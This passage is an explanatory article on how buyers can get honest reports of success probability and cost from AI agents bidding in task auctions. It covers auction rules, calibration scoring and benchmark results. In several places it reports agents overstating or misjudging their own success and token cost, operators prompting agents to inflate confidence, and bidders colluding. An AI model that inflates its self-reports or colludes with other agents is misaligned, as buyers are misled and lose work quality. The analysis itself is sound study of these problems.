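# How to get honest reports of ability and cost from AI agents that bid for tasks

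## What AI agents report when they bid for a task, and why the reports can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and carry out work over many steps. When several agents could do a task, the buyer (a person, a company or another agent) can choose among them with a reverse auction, in which sellers compete to do work for a buyer. Each agent bids before it starts work, and the bid usually contains a self-report, the agent's own statement of how likely it is to succeed, what the work will cost, or both. The buyer uses these statements to choose an agent, so an error or a lie in them can send the job to the wrong agent or set the wrong price.

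Each bid involves two parties besides the agent. The operator enters the agent in the auction and keeps what it earns. The provider supplies the base model, which is the language model the agent runs on. Several operators may use the same base model with different prompts and tools. A provider can also be an operator.

A buyer could skip the bids and predict for itself which agent will do best, as most systems that route queries between models do today. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves the prediction to the buyer, who carries the risk of failure but knows least about the models, and who has to profile every new one. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) argues that success and cost vary from task to task in ways nobody can fully predict from the model's name, so it isn't enough that the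 leading models are few and anyone can test them. An agent also includes a working environment, supporting software and whatever data its operator has given it, and the buyer sees little of this. The paper adds that bidding helps only if the agent's self-report adds something to what the buyer already knows.

### One auction from start to finish

Suppose a company wants a software bug fixed. It decides what will count as success, such as a set of automated tests that the repaired program must pass, and announces the task. Agents then bid. In Fradkin and Krishnan's benchmark, for example, the model is prompted to report the probability that it could complete the task correctly in one attempt and the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) that the attempt would use. The company ranks the bids and awards the job. The winner does the work, the company runs the tests, and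 payment follows. Chen and colleagues have the buyer commit publicly to its method of checking before anyone bids, so that it cannot tighten the test after seeing the work.

The sequence is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes it for networks of computers working on a problem too large for any one of them. A computer with a task to assign acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the form a bid should take and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid. The manager awards the contract, and the contractor returns a report when it has finished. In Smith's worked example, a simulated network for mapping vehicle traffic, node 25 announces a task for sensors in its area, node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors,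 and the award specifies which two of them to use.

Smith's bids were binding, but they included no price, and nobody earned anything by winning. The machines belonged to one cooperative system, and a manager could take a list of sensors at face value. Neither condition holds when the bidders are language-model agents with different owners. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which such agents outsource subtasks to one another. It notes that their skills are often qualitative and that an agent using them succeeds only some of the time, which makes a proposal hard to evaluate.

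The modern counterpart of Smith's bid message is the agent card, part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard through which agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Google released A2A in April 2025, and the specification reached stable version 1.0 in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 software providers that publish a card, with 2,667 skills between them. Take-up among AI firms themselves is lower, with 5 of 22 using A2A according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026).

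An A2A card is a file at a fixed web address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields for each skill: an identifier, a name, a description, tags, sample requests and the types of input and output. It defines skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", but includes no field for how likely success is or for a price. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, checked A2A cards and two other common formats and found that none had a place for reliability, the evidence behind a claim or the date when the claim lapses. Two agents can therefore publish identical cards even if one summarises contracts correctly nineteen times in twenty and the other only half the time. Buyers can't inspect an agent's model, tools or memory either, because A2A treats them as hidden. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises developers that other agents read the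 skills list when deciding where to send work, so its examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

A2A is a standard for discovery and delegation, so a buyer who wants an auction has to build one on top of it. Research systems differ in what they use as the bid. *Agora* (2026) describes a system in which each eligible agent reports its confidence on each piece of a task. The system corrects that figure, then subtracts a weighted measure of price and delay. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), the bid is a written plan. The system estimates cost partly from the plan's length, and a jury of all the agents, including the bidder, helps judge the plan's value.

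### Chance of success, cost and expected surplus

Whether an agent is the right choice depends on two facts that it or its operator may know better than the buyer: the chance p that its work will pass, and the cost c of making the attempt. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, put the problem in this form, because the standard solutions for allocating tasks had dealt with private costs and left out the possibility of failure. If a finished task is worth V to the buyer and a failed one is worth nothing, an agent's expected surplus is

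Vp − c.

The price does not appear, since it only moves money from the buyer to the operator. Take a task worth 100 dollars and three agents:

| Agent | Chance of success p | Cost c | Expected value Vp | Expected surplus Vp − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | $30 | $90 | $60 |
| B | 0.6 | $10 | $60 | $50 |
| C | 0.5 | $30 | $50 | $20 |

B is the cheapest, but a buyer who awards the job to the agent with the lowest cost loses 10 dollars of expected surplus. Paying only for success does not fix this by itself. An agent paid only when it succeeds must charge at least c/p to break even, which is 33.33 dollars for A and 16.67 for B, so B still has the lowest price. The most reliable agent is not always the best choice either. Under Fradkin and Krishnan's condition for choosing between a better and a cheaper agent, A beats B only when V × (0.9 − 0.6) exceeds 30 − 10, so the task must be worth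 more than about 67 dollars. For a 50-dollar task, B is the better choice, with an expected surplus of 20 dollars against 15 for A.

The formula assumes a single attempt, and Porter and colleagues likewise let the buyer assign each task only once. If the company could rerun B until the tests passed, and each attempt were independent, B would cost 16.67 dollars per success and yield a surplus of 83.33, against 66.67 for A. That advantage shrinks or disappears if there is a deadline or if B makes the same mistake every time it meets the same bug.

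### First price, second price and the meaning of "truthful"

Suppose all three agents are certain to succeed, so the buyer is unsure only of their costs. In a first-price reverse auction, the lowest bid wins and the buyer pays that bid. If B bids its cost of 10 dollars, it earns nothing. It does better by bidding just under 30 dollars, provided its operator guesses correctly that the rivals will go no lower. Every bidder has to make such guesses, and software can learn to make them. The bidding agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) adjust how far they shade their bids using only a record of wins and losses.

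In a second-price reverse auction, the lowest bidder still wins, but the buyer pays it the amount of the second-lowest bid. If B bids 10 and the next-lowest bid is 30, B receives 30. The economist William Vickrey proposed this rule for sealed tenders in 1961, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The rule encourages honest bidding because an agent's bid affects whether it gets the job but not how much it receives if it wins. An agent that bids above its cost can therefore only lose jobs that would have paid more than they cost. If it bids below its cost, the only extra jobs it can win are ones that pay less than they cost.

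Vickrey added that the rule saves bidders effort, since none of them needs to study the others. For the rule to work, he wrote, the bidders must not collude, and the winner must be able to trust that the second-best bid is real, because a dishonest buyer could invent one to get a better price. He suggested that a trustworthy third party hold and certify all the bids.

A rule is truthful if no single bidder gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. In Porter and colleagues' version, write θ for an agent's true pair (p, c) and θ′ for any other pair it might declare. The rule is truthful if, for every agent, every θ′ and every set of declarations by the rivals,

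expected profit when reporting θ ≥ expected profit when reporting θ′.

The expectation averages over the agent's possible success or failure, so an honest agent can still lose money on a particular job. The guarantee holds for one bidder acting alone.

When p is also private, changing how bids are ranked is not enough to make the second-price idea work. Porter and colleagues give the simplest failure, in which the buyer asks agents with no costs for their chance of success, picks the highest, and pays it a fixed sum if it succeeds. Every agent then declares a probability of one. A rule that seems more careful also fails, as the three agents above show. Suppose the buyer ranks bids by reported surplus and pays the winner 100 dollars times its stated p, minus the runner-up's reported surplus. If all reports are honest, A wins, receives 90 − 50 = 40 dollars and makes a profit of 10, while the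 buyer expects to keep 50. If C instead declares a p of one, its reported surplus rises to 70, it beats A, and it receives 100 − 60 = 40 dollars for work that costs it 30. The buyer's expected gain falls from 50 dollars to 10, and the total surplus from 60 to 20. A also has reason to exaggerate, because if B and C are honest, declaring a p of one raises A's pay from 40 dollars to 50. Chen and colleagues avoid this by making the payment depend on the result of the buyer's check and not on the stated probability.

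### Four sources of false reports

C's declaration might have been a lie or a sincere error. Mittal describes the confident wrong answers of language models as "faithful reports of mistaken beliefs", and current models do misjudge their own chances of success, some overestimating them and others underestimating them. An agent can also judge its work correctly but wrongly expect it to pass the buyer's test, as when sound code fails a badly written check. No payment rule removes these errors, because even a truthful rule can only draw out the agent's best estimate. An auction tends to make bad estimates matter more, because among agents of similar ability, the one that overrates itself is the most likely to win.

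Operators on an open network have an incentive to deliberately overstate their agents' abilities because making the claim costs them nothing. Mittal compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot tell good from bad pay everyone an average price and good sellers leave. An operator that spends money on testing and careful software earns no more than one that spends nothing and publishes the same claim, so it has reason to stop spending. Mittal's argument rests on theory and published benchmarks, not on new measurements of an actual agent market. It holds only if buyers have no other way to tell agents apart.

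Bids below cost are false reports about c. Some are mistakes, because the models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested expected to use far fewer tokens than they did. Others are investments. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, point out that an agent may take badly paid jobs to gain experience and build a reputation that attracts better ones. Suppose that A bids 5 dollars in the second-price auction on cost alone. It beats B and receives 10 dollars, for a net loss of 20 dollars. The auction makes the low bid unprofitable on this job, but an operator that values a good review at more than 20 dollars will still make it.

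Coordination can do harm even when the winner bids honestly. In the earlier auction that ranks agents by surplus, an operator that runs both A and B could keep B out. The runner-up would then be C, with a surplus of 20 dollars instead of B's 50, and A's honest bid would earn it 90 − 20 = 70 dollars instead of 40. Bidders can coordinate by agreement, as a bidding ring, or keep prices up without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Bhatt and colleagues list vulnerability to collusion as a known weakness of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, the family that includes the second-price auction.

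### Whose incentives count

All of this reasoning depends on what a bidder gains, but the money an AI agent earns goes to its operator. The money affects the agent's reports only if a person or a training process responds to it by changing the agent's prompt, bidding formula or model.

In Fradkin and Krishnan's auction simulation, the model states its probability of success and a number of tokens, and a formula sets the bid at the price where the agent would break even. This price is the sum of the token cost and the expected penalty for failure, divided by the stated probability. A model that gives the same answers under every payment rule cannot respond to incentives, but the operator who owns the formula can respond by changing it. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, each win or loss updates the part of the agent's software that sets the bid, so the training reward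 plays the role that profit plays in a textbook auction.

Prompts also affect bids. Fradkin and Krishnan say that in later auctions, prompt framing seemed to change bidding behaviour more than changes in the payment rule altered the accuracy of the allocation. The comparison is loose, since it sets a change in bids against a change in who won, but it is consistent with models responding more readily to wording than to payoffs. Buyers still face distorted reports, because an operator that notices what the payment rule rewards can add one sentence to the prompt telling the agent to state high confidence, which will shift every later report.

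The provider's interests may differ from the operator's. Zhang and colleagues say that bad conduct by agents may come from unintended flaws in training or from training that succeeds in maximising the profits of the company behind the model. Many AI services charge by the token, so the provider earns more from needlessly long answers, but an operator that buys its model by the token and sells finished work at a fixed price wants short ones. Even a payment rule that gives this operator every reason to report its costs honestly does not give the provider a reason to keep those costs low.

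## Measuring how well agents predict their own success and cost

A buyer can test how far to trust self-reports before running any auction. It asks each agent for its chance of success and expected token use on each test task, has the agent attempt the task, and compares the forecast with the result. Every agent has to attempt every test task, because a record of only the jobs an agent won would contain too many tasks on which it was unusually confident. Fradkin and Krishnan, for example, show each model a bug report and the commands that will test the repair before asking for these figures. They take pass or fail from a separate run and convert tokens into dollars at each model's average price per token.

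An agent's forecast has to be for the same environment in which it attempts the task. In Fradkin and Krishnan's tests, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 tasks when it could use an interactive shell and run the tests as it worked. It solved 24 of the same 50 when it had to submit a patch blind, even with a second try. A forecast of 63% would be too low in the first environment and too high in the second.

One attempt also gives little evidence about how likely an agent is to succeed at a particular task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four scientific tasks, five times in each configuration. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task in some runs but not others, and comparing configurations reliably took about five runs. A buyer who runs many tasks once each can estimate an agent's average error, but not its chance of success on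 any one of them.

### Scoring the forecasts

Write p for the stated chance on a task and y for the result, with y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a failure. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors over all tasks:

Brier score = average of (p − y)².

Zero is perfect and lower is better. The number means little without a comparison, so evaluators set it against a base-rate forecast, which gives the agent's overall pass rate r for every task and scores r(1 − r). The skill is then

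skill = 1 − Brier score / r(1 − r).

Negative skill means the buyer would have predicted better by ignoring the self-reports and using the pass rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. To compute it, the evaluator groups tasks by stated chance, takes the gap between the average stated chance and the pass rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the tasks.

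Suppose an agent states a 0.9 chance of success on each of five tasks and passes four, then states 0.6 on each of five others and passes two. The squared errors add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Forecasting the overall pass rate of 0.6 for every task would score 0.24, so the agent's skill score is about 0.06. The stated chances differ from the pass rates by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, which gives an ECE of 0.15.

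A fourth measure shows whether the agent can tell the tasks it will pass from those it will fail. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen passed task had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two other sets of forecasts for the same ten tasks show how the measures come apart:

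| Forecasts | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on every task | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, corrected | 0.200 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.71 |

The agent that states 0.6 every time has perfect calibration but gives the buyer no information about which tasks to give it. Correcting the original forecasts to 0.8 and 0.4 removes the calibration error but doesn't change how well they rank the tasks. An auction needs forecasts that are calibrated and also rank well. Krishnan and Fradkin's post *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* illustrates this with two bidders. If one states 90% and the other 60%, the first has to be more likely to solve that particular task.

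### What MarketBench found

Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

| Model | Pass rate | Average stated chance | Skill | Tokens used (rounded) | Forecast as a share of tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | −0.11 | 56,000 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 0.06 | 36,000 | 41% |
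| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 0.02 | 53,000 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −0.11 | 4,000 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −0.20 | 25,000 | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −0.31 | 28,000 | 9% |

The models performed almost equally well on the tasks, but their predictions of their own success differed widely. Gemini overestimated its success, and the three GPT models underestimated theirs. Only the two Claude models beat the base-rate forecast, and they did so only slightly.

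The paper's main text gives the median ratio of forecast to actual token use as 0.02, but a table in its appendix gives 0.19. The appendix figure is the right one for the six models together. Krishnan and Fradkin's post gives a median of 0.2 overall and 0.02 for Gemini alone. The last column above is consistent with these figures, since every model except Gemini forecast at least 9% of the tokens it used.

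Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the self-reports into bids. Each model bid alone against a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, which was drawn at random between 0 and 1 dollar. The model won if its break-even bid was below the reserve price, and a failure cost it 2 dollars. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both passed 80.6% of the tasks. The break-even formula explains most of this gap. At a stated chance of success of 92.9%, the expected penalty adds 2 × 0.071 / 0.929, or about 15 cents, to the bid. At 63.2% it adds 1.16 dollars, which is more than the highest possible reserve price. A stated chance equal to the true pass rate would add 48 cents.

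Underconfidence lost the bidder more money than overconfidence in this simulation. The underconfident GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known in advance which tasks it could solve. The overconfident Gemini earned 30.3 of a possible 39.1 cents. However, each auction had only one model, so the simulation could not show an overconfident model taking work from a better one.

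That could happen in a second experiment, in which the six models competed for 50 tasks. Each model bid a price and an estimated chance of success, and the highest-scoring bid won. If the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone in the same environment solved 24, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.3). Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the auction with a central router, a single call in which GPT-5.2-pro read the task descriptions and assigned the workers. The router solved 27 tasks, and a fresh run of the market solved 23. They attribute the market's drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more often and performed poorly.

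The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, more than the four-task gap between the router and the market, so the experiment doesn't establish that routers beat auctions. It does suggest that the market beat GPT-5.2 because it had several different models, since the router, choosing from the same six models, also beat GPT-5.2.

### Harder tasks and newer models

An agent that passes about 80% of its tasks can overestimate its success rate by at most about 20 percentage points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the reference solutions change 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, but a second agent on the same base model, reviewing the finished patch, put the chance of success at 73%. The corresponding figures were 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, and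 22% and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The gap between 22% and 77% therefore concerns work already done. Before the work, when agents in an auction would bid, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. Discrimination was no worse before the attempt than after it. AUROC beforehand was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, each slightly higher than afterward but within the margin of error. Agreement between models doesn't offer much protection either. Before the attempt, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

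Together with MarketBench, these results suggest that stated confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Gemini's pass rate fell from 81% on the easier benchmark to 22% on the harder one, while the chance of success it stated before starting work rose from 93% to 99%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and environments differed. But a buyer who corrects an agent's reports based on its performance on easy tasks could be badly wrong about hard ones.

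In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer or larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

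In the second experiment, a model received nine work contracts in a row, each paying 1 dollar for success and costing 1 dollar for failure, and it could decline any of them. The experimenters chose the tasks so that the model could solve half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and by the fifth contract accepted about half the offers. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and got only a little better at choosing the right ones. All the models made nearly rational decisions given their stated chances of success, so the problem was their estimates. This is fairly encouraging for auctions, since it suggests that a model with better estimates would also make better bids.

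In the third experiment, models gave a new estimate after every step of a longer task. Several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were clearly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

Tests on later models show smaller errors in some cases, and include both overestimates and underestimates. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overstated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two small models overstated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Each model's error was larger on the harder benchmark. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, so a buyer comparing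 their estimates would have had no reason to prefer either model. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

*AgentTime* (2026) covers stronger models but asks them to score programs they have just written, not to forecast success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, while Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. On one program that went badly, Sol and Opus 5 both guessed around 70%, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. The two pairs of models answered under slightly different conditions, but the shift from overrating in Opus 4.8 to usually underrating in Opus 5 is a reason to measure each new release instead of reusing the last one's correction.

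### Forecasting cost

Token use is harder to forecast than the MarketBench table suggests, because it varies even when the same agent repeats the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks. The most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. No forecast can remove that spread, so a bidder can at best predict the average.

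All eight models forecast too few tokens, even though each could inspect the code before estimating. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. Input tokens were the main difficulty, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the total grows with each file it opens. Experts' difficulty ratings are not much of a substitute, since they were only weakly related to how many tokens the agents used.

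An agent that wrongly expects to succeed is also likely to underestimate its cost. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, apparently because they kept searching and retrying without realising they were stuck. Both errors raise the agent's apparent expected surplus, Vp − c, and an operator that wins a task on such a forecast may abandon it.

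### Why the highest bid is the wrong one to believe

A buyer who picks the highest stated chance of success will tend to pick an overestimate, even if every agent is honest and right on average. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance on every task, but misjudge it from task to task and state 40%, 60% or 80% with equal probability. Each agent's statements average 60%, but the winning statements average 73%. The winners still succeed 60% of the time. With ten agents, the winning statements average almost 80%, and the success rate is still 60%. Economists call this the winner's curse. The winning bid is especially likely to contain a large error in its own favour, and more bidders make the problem worse.

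The buyer also gives some tasks to the wrong agent. Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70%. Agent B succeeds half the time regardless of what it states, and it states 20%, 50% and 80% on a third of the tasks each. B wins the third of the tasks on which it states 80%, so the buyer's success rate is 63%. Sending every task to A without an auction would have given 70%.

*Agora* reports this pattern on real benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of the better single model, an auction that uses the agents' raw stated confidence, and the same auction after the buyer corrects each agent's stated confidence.

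| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction, raw reports | Auction, corrected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific figures) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the uncorrected auction did worse than giving every question to one model. The exception, AIME, has only 30 questions. Some of the gain in the last column comes from splitting questions into steps rather than from better bids, including half of the improvement on MMLU-Pro. Comparing the two auction columns gives clearer evidence that correction helps.

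### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to show the agent its own record. Fradkin and Krishnan put a short history card before the forecasting prompt. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had passed 81.5% of the 92 other tasks, had predicted a 76.6% chance of success on average, and typically used 2.4 times the tokens it expected. The card also gave the corresponding figures for 21 earlier tasks from the same software project. Across the six models, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.062, and the average predicted chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. The median token ratio improved only from 0.19 to 0.25.

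Profits in the simulated auction did not improve, slipping from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, because the forecasts only became about as good as the base rate. Their skill rose from −0.107, clearly worse than the base rate, to −0.022. The cards taught the models their averages, which a buyer cannot use to decide which model suits which task. In the live market, a stricter version told each worker to start from its past pass rate and raise the figure only on direct evidence. Workers solved 28 tasks with it and 23 without it, but identical runs also differed by six tasks. The card adds only a few lines to the prompt, but someone has to run each new model on enough scored tasks to fill it in.

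The buyer can instead correct the reports itself. A calibrator is a formula, fitted to past forecasts and results, that converts an agent's forecast into the result that has usually followed such forecasts. Platt scaling, a common form, fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, applying it to GPT's after-the-fact estimates cut ECE to 0.01, while a prompt telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut it only to 0.30. The curve doesn't change how an agent ranks its tasks. GPT's estimates barely separated passes from failures (AUROC 0.58), so its corrected figures must mostly have been near its 35% pass rate. In an auction, each agent gets its own curve, so the correction affects who wins.

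*Agora* fits separate curves for different kinds of task, which reduced one model's ECE from 0.222 to 0.023. This requires many tasks with known answers, plus one confidence query per eligible agent for every piece of work. The correction weakens when the work differs from the fitting data. The calibrator was fitted to competitive programming, and on scientific code the corrected auction beat the single model by only 0.2 points. Updating the curve as results came in added 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro, but this used the true answers as feedback, which a buyer has only where it can check the work. Any such formula also assumes that operators keep reporting as they did before, so an operator can undo the correction by deliberately inflating its reports.

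Training changes the agent's estimates at the source. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewards an agent for its stated confidence c by the final result of the whole task:

reward = 1 − (c − y)².

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.76 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.67. If the reward were based on the plain distance between c and y, the same agent would earn the most by stating c = 1, so it would learn to exaggerate.

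Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-based household tasks, using 2,880 attempts per version. The training included a small term to keep the forecasts from bunching together. Expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed near 20%. Much of the improvement in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts.

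The result at the first step, before the agent has seen any response from its surroundings, matters more for bidding. AUROC there rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The training improved the agent's predictions of which tasks it could do, which is mainly what a bidder needs. On these tasks, it did not help the agent tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The evidence is limited to small models in text games, and the method requires access to the model's weights, so an operator that rents a closed model cannot use it.

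An operator in that position can leave the model unchanged and train a separate bidding program on what past jobs earned, as in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. On a news research task, a market of small models with these bidding programs succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 48% for the same model acting as a single central controller, but it cost about three times as much. With a different learning algorithm, the market succeeded only 40% of the time. The bidding programs also relied on a central model to assess the state of the work, so the system was not purely an auction.

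The buyer can reduce overestimates at little expense by describing the task better. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents that received full instructions overestimated their final scores less, and their runs were shorter and cost less. A tool that let agents check their answers against the reference solution reduced the overestimates sharply, while merely asking them to verify their work did not. Agents predicted these scores when they handed in their work, so both effects may be weaker for bids made before the work starts.

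### When to assign the work centrally

In an auction, every bidder's forecast costs money, but only one bidder does the job. Bai and colleagues measured what a forecast costs when the agent explores the code first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 32% of the cost of the task, GPT-5.2 spent less than 6%, and two older Claude models spent more than twice the cost of the task. Six bidders like Sonnet 4.5 would spend 1.9 times the cost of the job before anyone began it, and six like GPT-5.2 would spend about a third. Asking for a forecast without exploration costs far less, but the bidder then sees only what the buyer's own router could read.

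*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the waste. The platform posts a price for the task, and a specialist pays for a careful estimate of its own value only when the price is close to what it already expects. If the price is further away, a better estimate is unlikely to change its decision. According to the paper, bidding also has the advantage that specialists bear the cost of estimating their own value, which the platform would bear if it used a central router. However, specialists will try to recover that cost in their prices.

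Direct comparisons between markets and central controllers have had mixed results. MarketBench's router did slightly better than its market. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a later post from the same project, reports that putting a frontier model in charge of other models produced worse results than letting them compete, and cost four times as much. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, the market did clearly better on the news task. On a question-answering benchmark, it only matched a central controller running the same small model, 85.0% to 84.8%, and cost about eight times as much once the assessing model is included.

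Central assignment works better when the buyer has a few agents it can test itself, when one of them is best at nearly everything, or when tasks are so small that collecting bids would be a large part of the work. It is also the safer default until the buyer has a record it can use to correct the agents' reports. Bidding works better when agents come and go, hold data or tools the buyer cannot inspect, and do work the buyer can check. Fradkin and Krishnan favour a mixture in which agents bid and the buyer weights each bid by the bidder's record.

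A buyer with past results can test whether the bids are worth collecting. It predicts success on new tasks twice, once from its own records alone and once with the agents' stated chances of success added, and compares the Brier scores. If adding the stated chances does not lower the score, they contain nothing about success that the buyer did not already know.

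## Checking claims of ability against tests and past results

When stated ability decides who gets the work, an operator can win more of it by overstating its agent's ability. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) ran a simple simulation of this with ten agents whose true qualities were fixed between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02, and the other three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Prakash then ran 100 tasks under each of three rules.

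| Rule for choosing the agent | Average quality | Tasks won by exaggerators |
|---|---|---|
| Highest claim | 0.55 | 100% |
| Random choice | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 | 0% |

The setup almost guarantees this result. A buyer who always picks the agent with the highest claim gets that agent's quality, while a buyer who picks at random gets the pool's average quality on average. Relying on claims therefore does worse than chance whenever the agent with the highest claim is below average. The last row assumes perfect checks, because the simulated router reads each agent's true quality directly. The router also never learns from results, whereas a real buyer would probably notice a long run of poor work.

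Prakash also tried 36 combinations of pool size, share of exaggerators and size of exaggeration. Ranking by claims never did as well as ranking by true quality, but it was worse than random in only 10 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a wide margin.

A test with real models adds little evidence. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a second Haiku that claimed the highest quality but could answer only in one or two sentences. On ten reasoning tasks, answers averaged 8.90 out of 10 when the router chose models by their claimed quality and 9.30 when it chose at random. They also averaged 9.30 when Sonnet did every task, so always choosing the best model did no better than choosing at random. Sonnet graded all the answers, including its own.

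### How false claims drive out reliable agents

Prakash fixed the number of exaggerators in these experiments, but Mittal's lemons argument implies that the number will grow in an open market. Mittal's simulation has two kinds of agent, which succeed 92% and 55% of the time. Suppose the market has equal numbers of each, a success is worth $100, and buyers pay what they expect the work to be worth. Suppose also that making an agent reliable costs its operator $20 a job.

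Reliable and unreliable agents make the same claims, so buyers pay them all the same average price, 73.50 dollars. A reliable agent's operator keeps 53.50 of this, but would keep all 73.50 if it stopped spending on reliability. One operator's choice barely changes the average, so each has reason to stop. As more of them do, the price falls towards 55 dollars, and operators that can earn more elsewhere leave, which lowers the average further. If buyers could recognise a reliable agent, they would pay 92 dollars for it and its operator would keep 72. Each job done by an unreliable agent instead of a reliable one loses 17 dollars that buyers and operators could have shared.

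A credential can prevent this if it is cheap enough for reliable agents and too expensive for the others. Write g for the gain from passing as reliable, here 92 − 55 = 37 dollars. Mittal proves that the two kinds of agent separate only if

cost of earning the credential honestly ≤ g < cost of faking it.

In the simulation, most agents overclaim when faking costs less than g, and almost none do when it costs more. Mittal chose the costs and success rates, so the simulation illustrates the algebra but doesn't show what faking would cost in a real market.

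### Tasks with known answers

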